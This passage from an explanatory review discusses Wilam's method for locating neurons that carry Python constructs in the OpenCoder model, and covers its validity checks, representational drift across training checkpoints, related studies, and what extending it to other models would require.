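Two of the checks test whether sampling noise alone would produce a profile. In one, Wilam shuffles the "concept" and "checker" labels among a construct's prompts and recomputes the profile. In the other, he splits a single group of prompts in half and subtracts one half from the other. Across 31 constructs, the size of the real profile was a median of 10.7 times the 95th percentile for shuffled labels and 12.8 times the 95th percentile for split halves. The ratio was never below about six.

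These results rule out chance differences between prompts as the source of the profiles, but not systematic differences. If most loop prompts began with an assignment and no checker prompt did, the profile for `for` would include the response to assignments and would still pass both tests.

The untrained model provides another baseline, with carrier sets from the two draws sharing about 28 per cent of their members. Random sets share 5 per cent, and the trained model's carrier sets share about 84 per cent, so most of the repeatability appears only with training.

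Other checks found problems:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does each construct have the same token at the reading position? | 19 of 188 constructs fail, leaving 169 |
| Do concept and checker prompts contain the same surrounding constructs? | Not for any of the eight compound statements tested |
| Does the profile stay the same when the prompt mixture changes? | It moves by a median of 2.34 noise units, and by less than one for only 4 of 188 constructs |
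| Does prompt length matter? | It affects more than 5 per cent of neurons for eight statements, including 49 per cent for `for` and 55 per cent for `with` |
| Are the confidence intervals wide enough? | Not for 33 constructs, with one too narrow by a factor of 7.2 |

The failure to match surrounding constructs is the most serious because it affects what the profile measures. For compound statements, which include `for`, `if`, `while` and `with`, the share of prompts containing some other construct differed between the two groups by up to 68 percentage points, against Wilam's limit of 15. He could correct the mismatch for two statements, `for` and `with`, by weighting the checker prompts unequally. The correction moved the profile of `for` by 2.95 noise units without changing its carriers beyond noise. It moved the profile of `with` by 5.50 noise units, and the old and new carrier sets shared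 only 77 per cent of their members, whereas two draws would share at least 92 per cent. He reports the uncorrected profiles because the correction relies on a fraction of the prompts and makes the carrier sets less repeatable.

Some of this mismatch may be harmless. Wilam counted surrounding constructs over whole prompts, but code after the reading position cannot affect the activation there. Counting only the constructs before that position would show how much of the mismatch matters.

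The dependence on the prompt mixture is more a limit on what a profile means than a fault. A profile describes the response to `for` in a stated mixture of code, and a different mixture would give a somewhat different profile.

Wilam also reran four checks after finding an error in how his code matched activations to prompts. The correction lowered the median share of length-sensitive neurons from 3.9 to 2.4 per cent and strengthened the results of the two noise tests. No one else appears to have repeated the analysis.

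### A different unit selects different neurons

The carriers depend on what counts as a neuron's ordinary spread. Suppose two neurons both have an activation that is 1.0 higher in loops than in checker prompts:

| Neuron | Spread over all positions | Entry with that spread | Spread at keywords | Entry with that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

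The second neuron has the larger entry when all positions share a single spread, but the first does when keywords have a separate spread, even though neither neuron's response to the loop has changed.

The effect in OpenCoder is large. When Wilam used fewer kinds of position, the new carrier sets shared a median of 73 to 87 per cent of their members with the original ones, depending on which distinctions he dropped. For 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, this was less than carrier sets from two draws of prompts would share. Token class mattered more than position in the prompt.

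Wilam has a sound reason to separate positions, since a neuron that varies little at keywords may vary a lot at identifiers. But using 20 kinds of position is still a choice, and he has not tested divisions that cut across them. The calibrated method therefore replaces an arbitrary threshold with a better-motivated unit, though the list of neurons still depends on the researcher's decisions.

### Loss settles, but the carriers keep changing

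In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam applied the method to 35 checkpoints from OpenCoder's pretraining, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The title borrows a neuroscience term for when the neurons that carry information change but the animal's behaviour stays the same. Before analysing the checkpoints, he predicted in writing that the carriers of most constructs would stop changing at some point, but the results contradicted this.

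He measured the model's loss at positions where a construct's grammar restricts the next token, such as the colon after `for x in y`. Such positions exist for 16 of the 169 constructs, and he followed 24 series of them. Over the last 96 per cent of training, from 84 billion tokens to the end, the loss was flat in 20 series, rose in four and fell in none.

Over the same period, the model came to depend more on the current carriers. Wilam set each construct's carriers to zero and compared the rise in loss with the average rise for random sets of the same size:

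| Training tokens | Median extra loss in nats (95% interval) | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.14) | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.66) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

An extra loss of 0.40 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.67. The largest effect was for `try`, where removing the carriers raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing random neurons did. The normal loss for `try` is 0.088 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token would fall from about 92 per cent to below 1 per cent.

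This is better causal evidence than the ablation in Qwen, which had one value for each random comparison, but it does not show that the carriers serve only one construct. Many neurons are carriers for several constructs, and removing them may damage predictions throughout a program. Removing another construct's carriers would be a stricter control than removing random neurons.

Ablation also can't be used to determine which unit of spread is right. The median effect at the end of training was 0.73 nats with one spread for all positions and 0.40 with a spread that varies by position. Wilam explains that the varying spread leaves out neurons whose activations are large only because of their position, while ablation tends to produce larger effects for neurons with large activations.

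#### How much the sets change

None of the 169 carrier sets had settled by the last checkpoint. Near the end of training, about 46 per cent of a construct's carriers left the set over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, down from about 56 per cent at 84 billion tokens. Drawing new prompts at a single checkpoint would replace about 16 per cent, so the change slowed but remained well above the noise.

The result does not depend on selecting exactly 5 per cent of neurons. No construct settled at any cutoff from the top 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, and the full profiles, which have no cutoff, also kept changing. Using fewer kinds of position changed which neurons the method selected but had very little effect on the rate of change.

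Wilam revised his test for settling after seeing the data. The first version dated the settling of 12 constructs to the same checkpoint. He traced this to the spacing of the checkpoints, because the last ones were closer to those they were compared with and so seemed to change less. The revision is reasonable, and he tested it by adding artificial settling to the measured series. The new rule detected about 99 per cent of abrupt cases. It also detected nearly all gradual cases up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 trillion or later, so gradual settling late in training remains possible.

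The old carriers also seem to lose most of their role. By the end of training, only 14 per cent of the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens were still carriers. Removing that old set raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, which is compatible with either no special role or a moderate one. In a direct comparison, removing the old set raised the loss by 0.28 nats less than removing the current set.

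Of the neurons that left a set between neighbouring checkpoints, 57 per cent returned later, compared with 17 per cent of matched neurons that were also outside the set at the time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. Wilam describes the current set as a changing sample from a lasting pool of suitable neurons. Combining the carriers from several nearby checkpoints might therefore give a more stable list than a single checkpoint would.

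The cause of this drift is unknown. Wilam thinks the most likely explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training noise moves the model among them. An existing theory of such drift predicts that constructs that occur more often change more slowly, but he found no such relation. Change slowed for all 169 constructs on a separate branch of training where the learning rate decreased, but the training data changed at the same time, so the learning rate may not be the cause.

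#### What this means for comparing models

A list of carriers describes one checkpoint. Linear probes in OpenCoder are almost perfect both at 84 billion tokens and at the end of training, yet most of the carriers differ between the two checkpoints. If a researcher somehow matched the neurons of two separate models and found equally different sets of carriers, the difference would not show that the models process the construct differently, because two checkpoints from one training run can differ as much.

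Summaries of a profile may be more stable than its list of neurons, but stability alone does not make them informative. For `for`, the profile's average layer, weighted by response size, moved only from 11.9 to 10.9 between the first and last checkpoints. The untrained model had nearly the same value as the last checkpoint, 10.9. We can therefore learn little from this summary about where training placed the construct, and comparing depth between two models would require an untrained baseline for each.

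### Neurons that recur or persist

Other research has found much more stable neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used Gurnee and colleagues' approach to track universal neurons, which have close counterparts in models trained from other seeds. It examined five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps. The share of universal neurons rose from just under 5 per cent to nearly 6 per cent. More than 80 per cent of them were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90 per cent.

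Wilam argues that these findings do not conflict with his, because the two methods select different neurons. Nandan and colleagues start from a small minority of neurons whose activity on general text is similar across models. Wilam selects the 5 per cent of neurons that respond most strongly to each construct, and by the end of training 89 per cent of all neurons are in at least one of these sets. A neuron could keep almost the same activity pattern on general text while its response to `for` drops from just inside the top 5 per cent to just outside. The explanation is plausible, and applying both methods to the same checkpoints would test it.

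Drift may also depend on the architecture. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the dense model OLMo-7B with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE has 64 separate MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. The researchers scored each neuron by how much its output raised the log-probability of the right answer, using 906 factual, linguistic and other associations, such as that between a country and its capital. They calculated the Jaccard similarity between the highest-scoring 1 per cent of neurons at successive checkpoints.

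In OLMo, this similarity peaked at 10.2 per cent after about 70,000 steps and fell to 4.9 per cent by 600,000. In OLMoE, it reached 44.2 per cent after 1.2 million steps. If the sets are equal in size, the final values mean that about 9 per cent of the top neurons stayed in the set in OLMo and about 61 per cent in OLMoE. Random sets would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.5 per cent.

OLMoE's longer training does not explain the whole difference, since its average similarity was already 25.3 per cent between 100,000 and 600,000 steps, compared with 6.1 per cent for OLMo. But the models also differ in size, number of layers and training data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in data. They report no repeat measurement like Wilam's second draw of prompts, so some of OLMo's apparent change could be noise in the importance scores.

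### What another model would require

The basic design does not depend on Python or on OpenCoder, but Wilam would need to measure or rebuild several parts for a new setting:

| Part of the method | Another model, still Python | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, checker and baseline groups | Keep | Keep |
| List of constructs, parser and reference code | Keep | Replace |
| Prompts | Keep | Replace |
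| Test for a consistent token at the reading position | Repeat | Repeat |
| Ordinary mean and spread of each neuron | Measure again | Measure again |
| Noise tests, other checks and untrained baseline | Repeat | Repeat |

For a natural language, a grammatical tagger would have to replace the parser, and each word would need its own definition of an out-of-role use. A model without MLP neurons would need a different place to record activations. In mixture-of-experts models, most experts do not process a given token, so their neurons have no activation to standardise.

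Wilam has tried only the token test on a second model, Pythia-1.4B, where 166 of the 188 constructs pass. Five comprehensions and conditional expressions pass in OpenCoder but fail in Pythia because its tokenizer splits `for` differently, and two kinds of function definition pass only in Pythia. That leaves 164 constructs for comparing the two models.

The profiles themselves would still refer to different neurons. Wilam lists two training runs of one architecture as a case where the distance between profiles can be measured directly. But runs from different random starts have no shared neuron numbering, so direct measurement doesn't work for them, though it does for checkpoints of a single run, which keep the same numbering.

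Comparing relations between constructs avoids this problem. In OpenCoder, the carriers for a `for` loop and for the `for` of a comprehension share about a quarter of their members, compared with 5 per cent by chance and 87 per cent for two draws of the loop prompts. A researcher can compute a table of such overlaps among the 164 constructs for each of two models, then correlate the tables without matching any neurons.

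The second draw of prompts would show how repeatable each table is, and untrained copies of both models would give a baseline for the correlation. A first test would not need all the prompts. In the 31 constructs where Wilam checked this, a median of 56 prompts gave a profile with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the profile from all 720.
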